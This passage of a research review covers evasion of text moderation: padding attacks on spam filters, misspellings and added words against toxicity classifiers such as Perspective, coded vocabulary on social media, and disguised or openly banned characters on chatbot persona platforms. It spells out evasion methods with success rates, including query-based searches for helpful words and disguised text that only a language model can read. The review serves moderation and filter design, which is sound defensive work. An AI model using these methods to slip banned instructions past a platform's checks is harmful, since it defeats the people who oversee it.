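In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. One was a naive Bayes filter, similar to Graham's, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all its weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

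Random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam, because many spammers were already adding them. Common English words helped messages get past the filter, but a spammer needed at least 845 of them. Without access to the filter, the best method was to choose words frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam. A spammer with access could do much better by sending test messages and checking which ones arrived.

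| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Test messages | Maximum entropy: words needed | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the filter | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Any helpful words found by testing | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Most helpful words found by testing | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The first row is a best case for the spammer. The 112 words used against the naive Bayes filter came from news articles, and the 149 used against the other filter came from internet discussion groups. News words were the least effective against that second filter, where the spammer needed 735 of them. A spammer without access to the filter would not know which list to use.

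Lowd and Meek looked for words that would help spam get past a filter, using only whether the filter blocked each test message and not the score it gave. They started with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changed a word at a time until they had a message that was only just blocked. Then they added each dictionary word to that message in turn. They counted any word that got the message through as a "good word".

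The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter on ordinary mail, but it was easier to defeat by sending test messages. The word that most strongly indicated legitimate mail supplied 63% of the negative weight a typical blocked message needed to get through the maximum entropy filter, compared with 13% for the naive Bayes filter.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Padding had reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the padding in this test came from word lists used in the retraining, so a spammer with a new list would regain the advantage until the next retraining.

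In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) observed that companies selling Bayesian filters said padding didn't work in practice, while companies selling other kinds of filter said it did. Graham-Cumming, who worked on the Bayesian filter POPFile, reviewed the published tests and ran his own. In his test, only 0.04% of messages padded with random words got through. Padding worked better when each message contained a remote image that let him detect when the recipient opened it. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. Blocking remote images ended the attack. He advised retraining filters regularly and giving spammers no feedback.

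### Evidence outside the wording

Graham's program read the whole message, including the headers, the technical lines that record the sender and the route. In one spam message he analyzed, the fifteen most telling items came from both the headers and the body. Respelling "casino" leaves the headers unchanged, and Graham guessed that making them look innocent would be harder than rewording the message. In one study that Graham-Cumming reviewed, adding just 50 common words got spam past a Bayesian filter, but critics pointed out that the test messages had hardly any headers for the filter to use.

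Providers also began to track the reputation of senders, which a new spelling did nothing to improve. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how one service rated the domains that sent it mail. The service used SPF and DomainKeys to check that a message came from the domain it named, then classified each domain as spammy or not according to its reputation.

Links also exposed spammers, because most of them need the reader to visit a website. Graham predicted that filtering would reduce spam to a bland sentence and a link, and that filters would then have to judge the link. Fastmail, an email provider, reports in *Dec 17: The endless battle against spam* that under Gmail's filtering, a domain can start to acquire a bad reputation if a sender with a bad reputation links to it. Fastmail also noticed spammers trying to get around domain-based reputation systems,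 so these signals need upkeep too.

In *The War Against Spam*, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen call spam filtering a success story for machine learning. They report that Google's filters identify the overwhelming majority of spam, and that users seldom feel the need to check the spam folder for lost mail.

### Perspective in 2017

Comment moderation began with less information. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a free service that scored text for toxicity. It defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective scored short pieces of text without information about the writer, the target or the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that major publishers, including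 *The New York Times*, built it into their comment systems.

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested Perspective within weeks. They took nine insulting comments from the samples on its demonstration page, which covered climate change, Brexit and the US election, and altered the insults by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or inserting a full stop or spaces. The scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. For example, "It's stupid and wrong" went from 89% to 17% when two letters were swapped.

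Adding "not" to the same comments barely changed their scores. "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%, and all nine negated comments scored at least 65%. Perspective's scores depended on the insulting word rather than the meaning of the sentence, so it flagged insults even when they were negated but missed them when they were misspelled.

Anyone could see Perspective's score, and Hosseini and colleagues assumed an attacker who keeps trying alterations until one works. They described Perspective as "somewhat robust" to random changes, so the nine results show what a persistent person could achieve but are weak evidence of how often an accidental typo hid an insult. An alteration that worked in one comment usually worked in others, so an attacker could reuse it. Hosseini and colleagues did not test whether other people could read the altered comments, but most had only one or two changed characters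 in each insult, and the meaning is obvious.

They suggested training on altered words, correcting the spelling before scoring, and temporarily blocking users who repeatedly fail the check. They doubted that anyone could train a model on every variant of every word and warned that spelling correction could increase false positives.

### The same comments a year later

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, gave Perspective the same nine comments with the same alterations. The altered comments had averaged 14% in 2017. They now averaged 72%, and "It's stupid and wrong" with its two swapped letters scored 82%. The unaltered comments had also risen, from an average of 85% to 94%, but a general rise of nine points explains only a small part of the change. Perspective had evidently been updated. (The nine examples had been public for over a year, so the improvement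 may partly reflect training on those very spellings.)

Gröndahl and colleagues then tried their own alteration, removing all the spaces from each comment and adding the word "love". All nine scores fell below 40%, the threshold under which Perspective labeled a comment unlikely to be considered toxic. The average was 34%.

### Words against characters

The main experiment used seven hate speech classifiers from earlier research. Five took whole words as input, and the other two took runs of one to five characters. The difference matters when a word is misspelled. A word-based classifier trained on "casino" can't match it to "casinno". A classifier that uses runs of three characters splits "casino" into "cas", "asi", "sin" and "ino", and the first three also appear in "casinno".

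The table gives F1 scores for the hate speech class, which combine precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1. A classifier that finds no hate speech scores 0. The last two columns show the scores after Gröndahl and colleagues retrained each classifier on examples altered in the same way.

| Alteration | Two character-based classifiers | Five word-based classifiers | Character-based, retrained | Word-based, retrained |
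|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 | – | – |
| Two inner letters swapped | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 | 0.71 | 0.35–0.67 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.33–0.77 |
| Spaces added inside words | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 | 0.71 | 0.34–0.66 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.75–0.76 | 0.00–0.02 |
| 10 to 50 common words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.38–0.75 |

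Every alteration that changed words or spacing hurt the word-based classifiers more than the character-based ones. Removing the spaces defeated the word-based classifiers completely, because each comment became one long unknown word. Retraining could not help unless exactly the same comment came up again. The character-based classifiers lost some accuracy but recovered it with retraining.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because both character-based classifiers were trained on Wikipedia comments averaging 84 words, while the word-based ones were trained on tweets averaging about 20. Adding 30 words to a tweet dilutes it far more than adding them to a long comment. Gröndahl and colleagues also found that one word-based design handled padding much better when they trained it on a different collection of tweets. The advantage of character-based classifiers is clearest for changes in spacing,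 where the reason for it doesn't depend on the training data.

Removing the spaces and adding the word "love" lowered the scores of the word-based classifiers to between 0.00 and 0.01, and those of the character-based ones to between 0.52 and 0.55. For a word-based classifier, the comment became one unknown word and one very innocent word, so the innocent word decided the result.

Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the task and the method. A comment with one hateful sentence is hateful however many friendly sentences surround it, but a classifier that weighs all the words together lets the friendly words offset the hateful ones. The researchers suggest going back to methods that look only for hateful words, since innocent words can't outweigh a match. A blocklist does this, but it is also the kind of filter that misspelling defeats most easily, and the remedy for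 misspelling doesn't stop people from adding innocent words.

These attacks needed less information than the one in 2017. A program altered every comment in the same way without seeing any scores, although one version of the padding assumed the attacker could guess which words were common in the harmless training examples. Gröndahl and colleagues chose "love" by intuition. They did not test the altered comments on readers. For the swapped letters, they relied on psychological research showing that changes in the middle of a word interfere least with reading, and they conceded that removing the spaces makes a text much harder to read.

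### A retest published in 2025

*All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) reports a larger test of Perspective and HateSonar, an open-source hate speech detector. The work seems to date from 2019, though. It was a class project, its web sources were last accessed that year, and the text treats events of 2019 as recent. It therefore provides little evidence about Perspective in 2025, but it does show how the tools handled new alterations of new examples after the 2018 update.

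Kahu and Ahuja used 20,705 tweets from 2014 and 2015, most of which Perspective rated as toxic. To find the most toxic word in a tweet, they removed each word in turn and checked how far the score fell. They then applied seven alterations, including typos, look-alike characters, invisible characters and changes to the spaces between words, and counted how many tweets no longer scored above 0.66, the threshold for the toxic category.

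Typos were the least effective, moving 31% of the tweets out of that category on Perspective and 21% on HateSonar. The most effective combination moved 80% and 68%. Kahu and Ahuja's headline figure for Perspective is higher, at 86.8%, because it also counts tweets for which Perspective returned an unsupported-language error instead of a score. Counting these errors raised another combination's figure from 50% to 84%. Treating them as evasions makes sense only if a platform publishes comments its filter can't score instead of holding them for review.

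They also resubmitted the altered comments from 2017, which scored high, as Gröndahl and colleagues had found. So Perspective had learned the old examples, but simple alterations still worked on a large share of new ones.

The attacker in this test could see Perspective's scores and request up to 50 a second. The attacker also used those scores to choose the target words for HateSonar, so being able to query one filter helped against another. There is little evidence that the altered tweets stayed readable. Kahu and Ahuja showed some of them to their classmates, who all agreed that the hateful meaning was intact.

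### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

Nobody will therefore be able to repeat the tests above. Their results were hard to compare even while the service was running, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) recommends recording the date of every score for this reason. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts were no longer labeled toxic and 232 were newly labeled toxic, which cut the total labeled toxic by 49%. A platform that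 kept its old threshold would have started passing a lot of text that it used to flag.

Hartmann and colleagues also reported that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit the published documentation didn't mention. A filter with that limit would check the first third of a full 1,500-character custom instruction and ignore the rest.

### What carries over to persona fields

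A filter that relies on familiar words will miss an unfamiliar spelling in a persona as readily as in an email, but error rates measured on other kinds of text don't carry over to personas. When Gröndahl and colleagues tested classifiers on a different collection of comments from the one used to train them, F1 scores fell from 0.70–0.86 to 0.11–0.51, even though no words were disguised. Persona definitions differ from tweets at least as much as tweets differ from Wikipedia comments, so a platform needs to test its filter on personas.

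Padding is easier for persona writers than it was for spammers, who had to add words unrelated to their message. Old Marten's definition already contains a few hundred words about knots, weather and lamp oil, which serve as padding if one sentence breaks the rules. Length limits don't prevent this. At about six characters a word, the 112 to 149 words that Lowd and Meek needed without access to the filter take up 670 to 890 characters, or roughly half of a 1,500-character field.

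A platform can reduce the effect by scoring each sentence separately and acting on the highest score, but it can't divide the text much further. When Kahu and Ahuja had Perspective score each word as if it were a sentence, the word they considered most toxic often didn't get the highest score, probably because the context was gone.

The advice to deny feedback is hard to follow when an author is waiting to hear whether a persona has been saved. Even a yes or no is enough for the search Lowd and Meek describe. Limiting attempts would slow it down. At 20 attempts a day, the 3,083 tests needed for the naive Bayes filter would take about five months, though an author with several accounts could go faster. A limit does less against misspelling, since Hosseini and colleagues found working disguises by hand. It does nothing if the platform uses a moderation service that anyone can access, because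 an author can test drafts there first.

Retraining a persona filter will probably be slower too. Spammers send the same text to enormous numbers of people, many of whom mark it as spam, so the filter soon has the handful of examples it needs to learn a new spelling. But an author saves a persona only once, and if it is private, nobody else sees it, so a disguised word may never reach the training data.

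Spammers also needed volume. Graham estimated that spam drew at most 15 replies per million messages, so a filter that blocked most spam could make the business unprofitable. Someone saving a forbidden persona needs to get past the filter only once, because the saved text then applies to every conversation. Even a filter that misses only one attempt in a hundred could barely delay an author who keeps trying.

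Email filters could rely partly on signals other than words, but chatbot personas mostly lack those signals. A persona doesn't come from an outside server, so there is no sending domain to rate, and its text can affect the chatbot without including a link. The platform does have a record of which account saved the text and whether that account has failed earlier checks. Hosseini and colleagues' proposal to temporarily block repeat offenders relies on this information.

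Spam and abusive comments also had to be readable to people, which limited how heavily anyone could disguise them. A greeting has the same limit because visitors see it. A definition that visitors can't open only has to make sense to the chatbot, and large models can read some text that people find almost unreadable, such as words with all their letters shuffled. Such a definition could therefore contain disguises that would have been useless in an email. None of these spam and toxicity studies checked whether a language model could follow the altered text, so they measured how often a filter missed a disguise, but not how often the disguised words would have worked as instructions.

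## How does coded vocabulary pass without any misspelling?

A code word is spelled correctly, so spelling correction and normalization can't expose it. Suppose a platform bans gambling promotion, and a group of its users agrees to write "aquarium" for "casino". An author then saves a persona who loves to take visitors to the aquarium.

The platform could add "aquarium" to its blocklist, but that would also block personas for fish keepers and marine biologists that mention the word. If 1,000 personas mention an aquarium and 20 of them use the word as code for a casino, the new entry would wrongly flag the other 980.

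Learning from examples also works less well on coded words than on misspellings. Graham expected respelled words to make spam easier to catch because nobody uses them in legitimate mail, but plenty of people write about real aquariums. Suppose the word occurs twice per 100 gambling personas and once per 100 harmless ones. Graham's formula, which doubles the harmless rate, then gives 0.02 / (0.02 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.5. That score counts neither for nor against the persona, even though the word is twice as common in gambling personas.

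### Invented words, euphemisms and borrowed words

Some code words are easier to add to a blocklist than others. "Seggs", a common substitute for "sex", began as a respelling that, as PBS explains, swaps one consonant sound for a similar one. So many people now spell it the same way that it is effectively a new word. A blocklist can include it, and it has no unrelated meaning that would cause false positives.

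"Unalive" is a euphemism for "kill" or "dead". A filter can easily find it, but the word alone doesn't show whether the writer is joking, writing a murder mystery or asking for support. WBUR (2026) traces its spread from a children's Spider-Man cartoon to mental health communities on TikTok that were trying to avoid censorship.

Ordinary words with a second meaning are the hardest to filter. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun says that "accountant" was a code word for "sex worker" before TikTok existed. *The words you can't say on the internet* (BBC News, 2025) reports that in August 2025 thousands of people posted about a "music festival" in Los Angeles when they meant protests against immigration raids. In one video, chanting protesters marched behind the speaker, which made the real meaning clear,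 but a filter that checks only text would find nothing suspicious.

People can also invent new substitutes quickly. Calhoun found TikTok users replacing the word "white", as in "white people", with emojis or descriptions of white objects, and there are so many white objects that users are unlikely to run out of substitutes.

### What happened when Instagram restricted tags

Around April 2012, Instagram began restricting hashtags (searchable labels on posts) that people used to share content promoting eating disorders. Users could still write the banned tags, but searches no longer returned them, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). Other tags stayed searchable behind a warning with links to help. A team led by Stevie Chancellor examined about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how people reacted.

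People used the banned tags less but replaced them with respelled versions. The team found 672 respellings of 17 restricted tags, or about 40 each. A tag is useful only if other people search for it, so the respellings worked as a shared vocabulary, like "seggs".

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, measured how far respellings had moved from the originals by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. For example, "kasinno" is two steps from "casino". Versions three and four steps away became more common over time, and about one post in ten contained a tag four steps from the original. A filter that allows for only one typing error would miss such a tag, but allowing for four would make it match "casino" with "cabin", "basin" and "raisin".

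Twitter did not restrict the tags, which makes it a useful comparison. After Instagram's restrictions, the share of posts with a respelled tag rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram. The share on Twitter changed by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. Over the whole period, 51.9% of the Instagram posts contained a respelled tag, compared with 15.0% of a much smaller sample of 4,043 tweets.

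That last gap is probably exaggerated. The researchers couldn't search Instagram for the banned tags, so they probably missed posts that used only those tags. The rise over time is better evidence, because they collected posts from before and after the restrictions in the same way.

Georgia Tech reported that respelled tags drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than the originals, and concluded that the ban had made matters worse. But when Stewart and colleagues allowed for differences in popularity between users in the follow-up study, a respelled tag by itself made no significant difference to likes or comments, so some of the 15 to 30% may reflect who used the respelled tags. Tags further from the original spelling did attract slightly more likes. The ban clearly failed to break up the community, but the evidence that it made the posts more popular is weaker.

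Newcomers used the respelled tags most, then moved back toward the standard spellings the longer they stayed. Stewart and colleagues suggest newcomers may have wanted to show they belonged. Some may also have been existing members who had opened new accounts after Instagram banned them and were being more careful.

Posts with the respelled tags also mentioned self-harm and isolation more often than posts from the wider eating disorder community did. Chancellor's team suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing people links to organizations that offer help, or offering search terms related to recovery.

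### Why TikTok creators use coded words

Many people use coded words for content that breaks no rules. Nineteen TikTok creators explained why in interviews in June and July 2022. They had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and made videos about subjects such as sex education, LGBTQ+ life, books and pole dancing. Most believed that TikTok searched on-screen text, captions and hashtags for keywords, and seven also suspected that it scanned the audio.

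They based these beliefs largely on trial and error. One creator wrote "harassment" in an educational video about sexual assault, and TikTok removed the video for harassment or bullying. Similar videos stayed up when the creator altered the word. Another said TikTok hid the first ten attempts at a video mentioning "gay" and "trans", and recommended only the eleventh to viewers, after a lot of rewording.

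The creators needed substitutes that the filter would miss but viewers would understand. Several found that TikTok easily detected words with digits in place of letters, so they switched to new words. When some of those words stopped working too, they tried emojis, gestures or whispering.

These accounts don't show how often TikTok's filter made mistakes. The interviewers recruited people who already used coded words, and without access to TikTok's records, they couldn't check why it had removed a video. Some creators admitted that they were guessing.

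Their suspicion of bias has some basis. According to BBC News, documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress content from users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. TikTok called this a "blunt" measure against bullying that it no longer used. Calhoun found that people of all backgrounds used coded words, but those who most feared suppression were mainly from marginalized groups. She noted that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation, so nobody outside the company can measure any difference in how it treats these groups.

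Some of the audience won't understand coded wording. After TikTok removed several of his videos, the comedian Alex Pearlman started using a nickname for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but he told BBC News that many viewers wouldn't know whom he meant. TikTok sometimes flags the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's reporting on drug policy and extremism almost immediately. According to the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*, Deutsche Welle's staff alter words with symbols, numbers and asterisks, but avoid euphemisms because these can be specific to one language or group.

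A filter that learns the coded words can again flag legitimate content. "Le dollar bean" comes from a text-to-speech program's mispronunciation of a disguised spelling of "lesbian", and Yates reports that it became a popular way for lesbian TikTok users to describe themselves. A platform that treated the phrase as a sign of a violation would penalize the people who adopted it to avoid wrongful removal. A filter could also flag a sex education chatbot because its builder wrote "seggs" in the instructions out of habit.

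### Do creators alter the words that filters flag?

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, compared creators' behavior with the judgments of two commercial filters. Zhao collected 200,913 Chinese movie recaps, which are videos that narrate a film's plot, from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The creators spoke normally but altered some words in the captions, typically by replacing a Chinese character with the first letter of its romanized pronunciation. In one caption, the second character of the word for "elf" became an L.

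The captions were part of the picture, so Zhao used software to read them from the video frames. GPT-4o then picked out words that looked altered and suggested the originals. Zhao checked the suggestions by hand, compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms, and used it to count how often each word appeared altered or plain. The dictionary covers only terms that replace Chinese characters with Latin letters, not emojis or euphemisms, so the results understate how much coded language the creators used.

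About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained at least one altered word. But even the words in the dictionary usually appeared in their plain form:

| Topic | Times altered | Times plain | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |
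| Medicine | 1,046 | 87,713 | 1.2% |
| All 15 topics | 89,765 | 3,223,910 | 2.7% |

Zhao then took a random 5% of the caption text, restored the original words, and ran it through Cizhua and Check51, two tools that creators use to look for risky words before they post. Between them, the tools flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, or 36%. (A 5% sample should contain about 4,500 alterations, so the 171 are presumably distinct words.) The tools also flagged words that creators had left alone, Cizhua 947 times and Check51 3,116 times.

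So creators altered many words that the tools rated safe and left unchanged many that the tools rated risky. This doesn't show whether the creators misjudged the risk, because neither tool is Douyin's own filter, and a company that sells warnings has an incentive to give too many. The tools' ratings also differed, with Check51 classing 61% of the altered words as generally forbidden and Cizhua classing about half as merely sensitive.

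The words creators alter match the restricted words more closely where a written rule exists. Chinese advertising law bans absolute claims such as "the best". Douyin's vice president, Liang Li, has said that the platform's restrictions on wording apply only to e-commerce, but creators altered words such as "most" and "first" in ordinary videos too. They altered such words more often where the rule was more relevant, 3.0% of the time in the 498 videos that included an advertisement read by the creator, compared with 2.2% in videos without advertisements that the same channels posted on the same days. However, they altered words about the police less often in the videos with advertisements (1.3%) than in those without (3.3%), and Zhao could not explain why.

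False beliefs about filters can last because creators rarely learn why a video did badly. The success of coded videos can also seem to confirm such beliefs. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence that platforms had suppressed news of the Los Angeles protests, but viewers enjoyed being in on the "music festival" code, so they engaged more with videos that used it. Those videos became more popular than ordinary protest videos, which convinced people that the censorship was real.

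YouTube, Meta and TikTok told BBC News that they don't keep lists of banned words. But TikTok's search function has treated some phrases differently. To find people to interview in 2022, the researchers searched the app for 70 coded terms. For three of them, it showed a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline number instead of videos.

### The life of a code word

A code word becomes useful when enough people know it, and they usually learn it by seeing it used or explained. "Unalive" spread well beyond the TikTok communities that adopted it. *The Washington Post* explained it to general readers in an April 2022 article, which Language Log's *Algospeak* quotes. According to *Scientific American*, people now use it offline too.

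Moderators can read the same explanations, follow the word from post to post, and add what they find to a filter's training data. Many of the interviewed TikTok creators had noticed that the platform detected substitutes over time. One said the filter would recognize "seggs" once the word had appeared often enough.

People then look for a replacement, which may not be a word. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how bans on particular terms led users to adopt coded spellings, and how communication through images and sounds further weakens filters that rely on text. The meanings of those images and sounds also change quickly, so a collection of examples from a few years ago would miss some current signals and include material that had no special meaning at the time.

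Not every code word follows this path. Calhoun says that many fade after brief popularity, while "unalive" has remained in use for years. BBC News points out that TikTok would presumably have suppressed the word by now if the company really wanted to limit videos about murder. Moderators may also leave a well-known code word alone because many people use it legitimately.

A list of code words therefore lacks the newest words and keeps old ones after the people it was meant to catch have stopped using them. Suppose moderators take eight weeks to discover that "aquarium" means "casino" and block it, and the gamblers switch to another word two weeks later. The entry catches gamblers for two of the ten weeks they use the word, and after that it flags only people writing about real aquariums.

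Choosing a more obscure word delays discovery, but it also makes the message harder to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express this trade-off as a product that someone evading a filter would try to make as large as possible:

U × (1 − D)

U is the share of readers who understand the message, and D is the probability that the filter catches it. On average, the message gets through to U × (1 − D) of its intended readers. Suppose 40% of readers understand a new code word and the filter catches it 5% of the time. The message then gets through to 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% of its intended readers. A year later, 90% understand the word, but the filter catches it 70% of the time, so the share falls to 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%.

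Fillies and colleagues tested the trade-off on 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. They altered one to five important words in each, using seven methods that included respelling, emojis and code words. They then asked seven language models to classify each sentence as misinformation or not and, in a separate test, to recover the original words.

Code words were the most effective at avoiding detection. Hiding half of the sentences took an estimated 1.7 to 3.7 code words per sentence, depending on the model. Respelling words with digits or symbols worked much less well, and for six of the seven models, even five respelled words per sentence did not hide half of the sentences. But code words were also hard to understand. About one per sentence was enough to reduce the models' success at recovering the original words to half.

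Fillies and colleagues did not test human readers, and no community had agreed on the substitutes they used as code words. A group that already shares a code would understand it much better than the models did, so it could use more code words before its messages stopped making sense. The results also come from only 20 sentences on one subject, and the study used models in place of a platform's filter.

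Code words on social media get exposed because they have to reach a large audience. A code that thirty people share can work for them without ever appearing in a newspaper, and the author of a private persona needs only the chatbot to understand the code.

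## What has been found on platforms where users write personas?

Creators on persona platforms misspell names and describe banned subjects indirectly, but much of the banned material researchers found there appeared under correctly spelled names and labels. Nobody has measured how often an altered name gets past a filter that would have blocked the original.

### What people build

Two research teams have collected public characters from Character.AI in bulk. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, analyzed 2.1 million English greetings gathered between July 2024 and January 2025. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025. They examined 2,468 of these closely, 1,468 of them among the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random. (Character.AI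 filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The platform was still running then, but both collections describe it as it was more than a year earlier.)

Most of what people build is fiction. Lee and Joseph found that a quarter of the characters belonged to a fandom (the fans of a particular game, series, book or celebrity) by their strictest count, and 54% by a looser one. About half of the random characters that Kieserman and colleagues examined had an intimate relationship with the user, from a secret crush to a marriage. Some of these also fell among the 12% of random characters and 22% of popular ones that involved violence or abuse, a category that included mafia bosses and shouting husbands.

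A blocklist of violent words would therefore flag many characters that are no worse than an ordinary thriller. If the 12% held for the whole collection, that would be about 690,000 characters. Names are no easier to filter. Lee and Joseph counted 22.3 billion interactions with fandom characters, of which about 2.2 billion were with imitations of real people, such as pop singers, athletes and YouTube personalities. A platform that allows most of these imitations needs a list of the people users may not imitate.

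### How much of a persona outsiders can see

Character.AI's creation form allowed up to 20 characters for a name, 50 for a tagline, 500 for a description, 4,096 for a greeting and 32,000 for a definition. Only the name and greeting were required. The definition made up almost nine-tenths of the available space, and its author could keep it private.

Lee and Joseph found a description for 33% of the characters they collected and a definition for only 4%. They concluded that authors rarely used these fields. That may be right, but some of the other 96% could have had definitions that the researchers' software couldn't see. Neither team could collect private characters.

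Even most public characters attract few users. Half of the characters in Lee and Joseph's collection had 373 interactions or fewer, while 1.6% accounted for more than 80% of all interactions. A disguised name on an unpopular character may therefore go unreported for a long time.

### Altered names and indirect descriptions

The most direct evidence of disguise comes from *Character Flaws*, published in March 2025 by Graphika, a company that analyzes online communities. Graphika searched five persona platforms (Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) for characters active at the end of January 2025 that sexualized minors, encouraged eating disorders or self-harm, or promoted hatred and violent extremism. To learn how creators worked, its analysts also took the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums about chatbots, grouped the posts by meaning,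 and read archived 4chan threads and public Discord servers.

The analysts saw creators use alternative spellings in persona names, "almost certainly to avoid triggering moderation filters". For example, close to a dozen characters imitated Luigi Mangione, the alleged shooter of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Their creators often misspelled his name and relied on a picture to show who he was.

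Graphika defines "almost certainly" as a probability of 95% to 99%. That range describes the analysts' confidence in their explanation, not how often the trick worked. They did not submit correct and altered names to see which ones a platform accepted, quote any creator explaining a misspelled name, or count the altered names. There can't have been many in this example, since there were about a dozen Mangione characters on five platforms.

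The word "often" also implies that some of the characters had his name spelled correctly. If so, at least one platform accepted the real name, and a creator there had no need to change it. The mix of spellings could also have arisen because the platforms had different blocklists, or because one started to block the name after the first characters appeared.

Graphika was less sure about indirect wording, such as ordinary words that imply a character's age without stating it, or an innocent-looking name for a banned subject. It judged it "likely" (55% to 80% on its scale) that users chose such wording to get around moderation. But some descriptions that left out an age also contained explicit words for abuse, which any blocklist could include. Someone trying to evade a word filter would presumably have avoided those first. Many harmless stories also need words that hint at age. In Kieserman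 and colleagues' random sample, 14% of the characters had a school or educational setting.

A misspelling can also be a mistake. Kieserman and colleagues quote a greeting, from a character with 23 million interactions, that describes a short-tempered partner who gets "a bit biolent". This is more likely a typing error than a way around a filter for "violent", because B and V are next to each other on the keyboard and another character in the same study has "violent" spelled correctly in its description.

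There is some evidence that users change their wording on purpose. Reddit users in the same study exchanged advice on getting around Character.AI's filters, and one recommended playing with the language. But that advice was about getting more explicit replies during a conversation, not about saving a persona.

### Banned personas under plain names

Creators need to disguise their wording only if the platform enforces its rules, and platforms often did not. Graphika found more than 10,000 characters that creators had openly labeled as sexualized minors or as role-play involving them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, while the other four platforms together had a little over 100. The eSafety Commissioner later found that Chub AI had few checks to evade.

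Graphika's count probably makes open labeling look more common than it is, because the analysts found characters by searching for particular terms and so missed many authors who disguise them.

Journalists also easily found plainly named characters on other services. Futurism found imitations of school shooters on Character.AI, often with the killers' full names and pictures, and concluded that the creators had not tried to hide them. Character.AI's terms banned excessive violence and the promotion of violent extremism. NBC News found two dozen user-made characters on Instagram with names such as Taylor Swift, Harry Potter and Adolf Hitler, according to Language Log's *New AI Pal problems*.

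Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI's word filter blocked some entries in the creation form, such as slurs and profanity. But they also found a character whose description called him a pedophile, and it was still there several months after they reported it to the company. The word may have been missing from the blocklist, or the filter may not have checked that field. The character's creator may also have saved it before the company added the word, since a filter that runs when text is saved doesn't automatically recheck older text.

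OpenAI's GPT Store had a similar problem in its first months. OpenAI had banned GPTs meant to foster romantic relationships, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as of March 2024, a search for "girlfriend" returned several GPTs with that label. A search for "sweetheart" also returned a significant number of virtual girlfriends.

Su and colleagues present "sweetheart" as a way around a ban on "girlfriend", but "girlfriend" still worked, so someone who wrote "sweetheart" in a persona had no filter to evade and may simply have preferred the word. Suppose a platform bans fortune-teller personas but never checks for them. Of 100 such personas, 80 use the word "fortune-teller" and 20 use "stargazer". A researcher who notices the 20 might conclude that they evaded a filter, although no filter stopped the other 80.

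To tell evasion from ordinary word choice, a researcher would need to know whether "stargazer" became more common after the platform started blocking "fortune-teller". This kind of comparison was possible in the Instagram studies but not in the GPT Store study, which covers a single period.

Su and colleagues also examined 1,000 GPTs more closely and identified eight that broke the rules. Several were easy to recognize from their names, including "Girlfriend Luna", "Slot Machine Scout" and "VulgarBot". This share is not a reliable estimate for the whole store, because the researchers favored GPTs that could handle files or run code, which romantic companions don't need to do.

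### How other fields carry the meaning

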